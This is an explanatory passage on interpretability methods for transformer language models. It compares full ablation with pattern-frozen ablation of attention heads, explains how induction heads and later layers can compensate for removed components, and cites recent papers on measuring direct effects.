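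Some attention heads depend on earlier heads to attend to the right place. An induction head, for example, continues a repeated sequence by finding the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. To do this, it relies on an earlier head that records which token came before each position. If we ablated the earlier head with the attention patterns frozen, the induction head would still attend to the right place, and we would underestimate the earlier head's importance.

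Freezing the patterns does not prevent all self-repair either. In a model with only attention layers, it makes the remaining computation linear apart from normalisation, so ablating a head simply subtracts every term that passes through it. In an ordinary transformer, the feed-forward layers can still respond, and they supplied almost all of the compensation at Chinchilla's layer 23. Measuring the direct effect alone requires holding more of the model fixed:

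| Held at original values | What the change in output measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The total effect, including all self-repair |
| Later attention weights | The effect without changes in where later heads attend |
| All later outputs and the normalisation scale | The direct effect |

Researchers who zero attention weights can either let later layers recompute their attention or freeze it. If they block attention to a name in layers 10 to 15 and let the model recompute, heads in layer 16 may attend to the name more than before and make up for some of the loss. Freezing the attention weights from layer 16 onwards prevents this, and comparing the two results shows how much the change in later attention mattered. Blocking attention to the name in every layer would also stop later heads from attending to it, but they could still shift their attention to other words.

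Full and pattern-preserving ablation of heads can give similar results, as *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports. However, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes attention to calculate exact direct effects between parts of a model, and notes that this leaves out any effect on the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) addresses this gap with a method for tracing what produced the patterns.

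An auditor who wants to know what a model would do if it could not attend to a name should let the later layers recompute, because they would also be able to compensate in the deployed model. Freezing them is more useful for working out how the model reached an answer it has already given.
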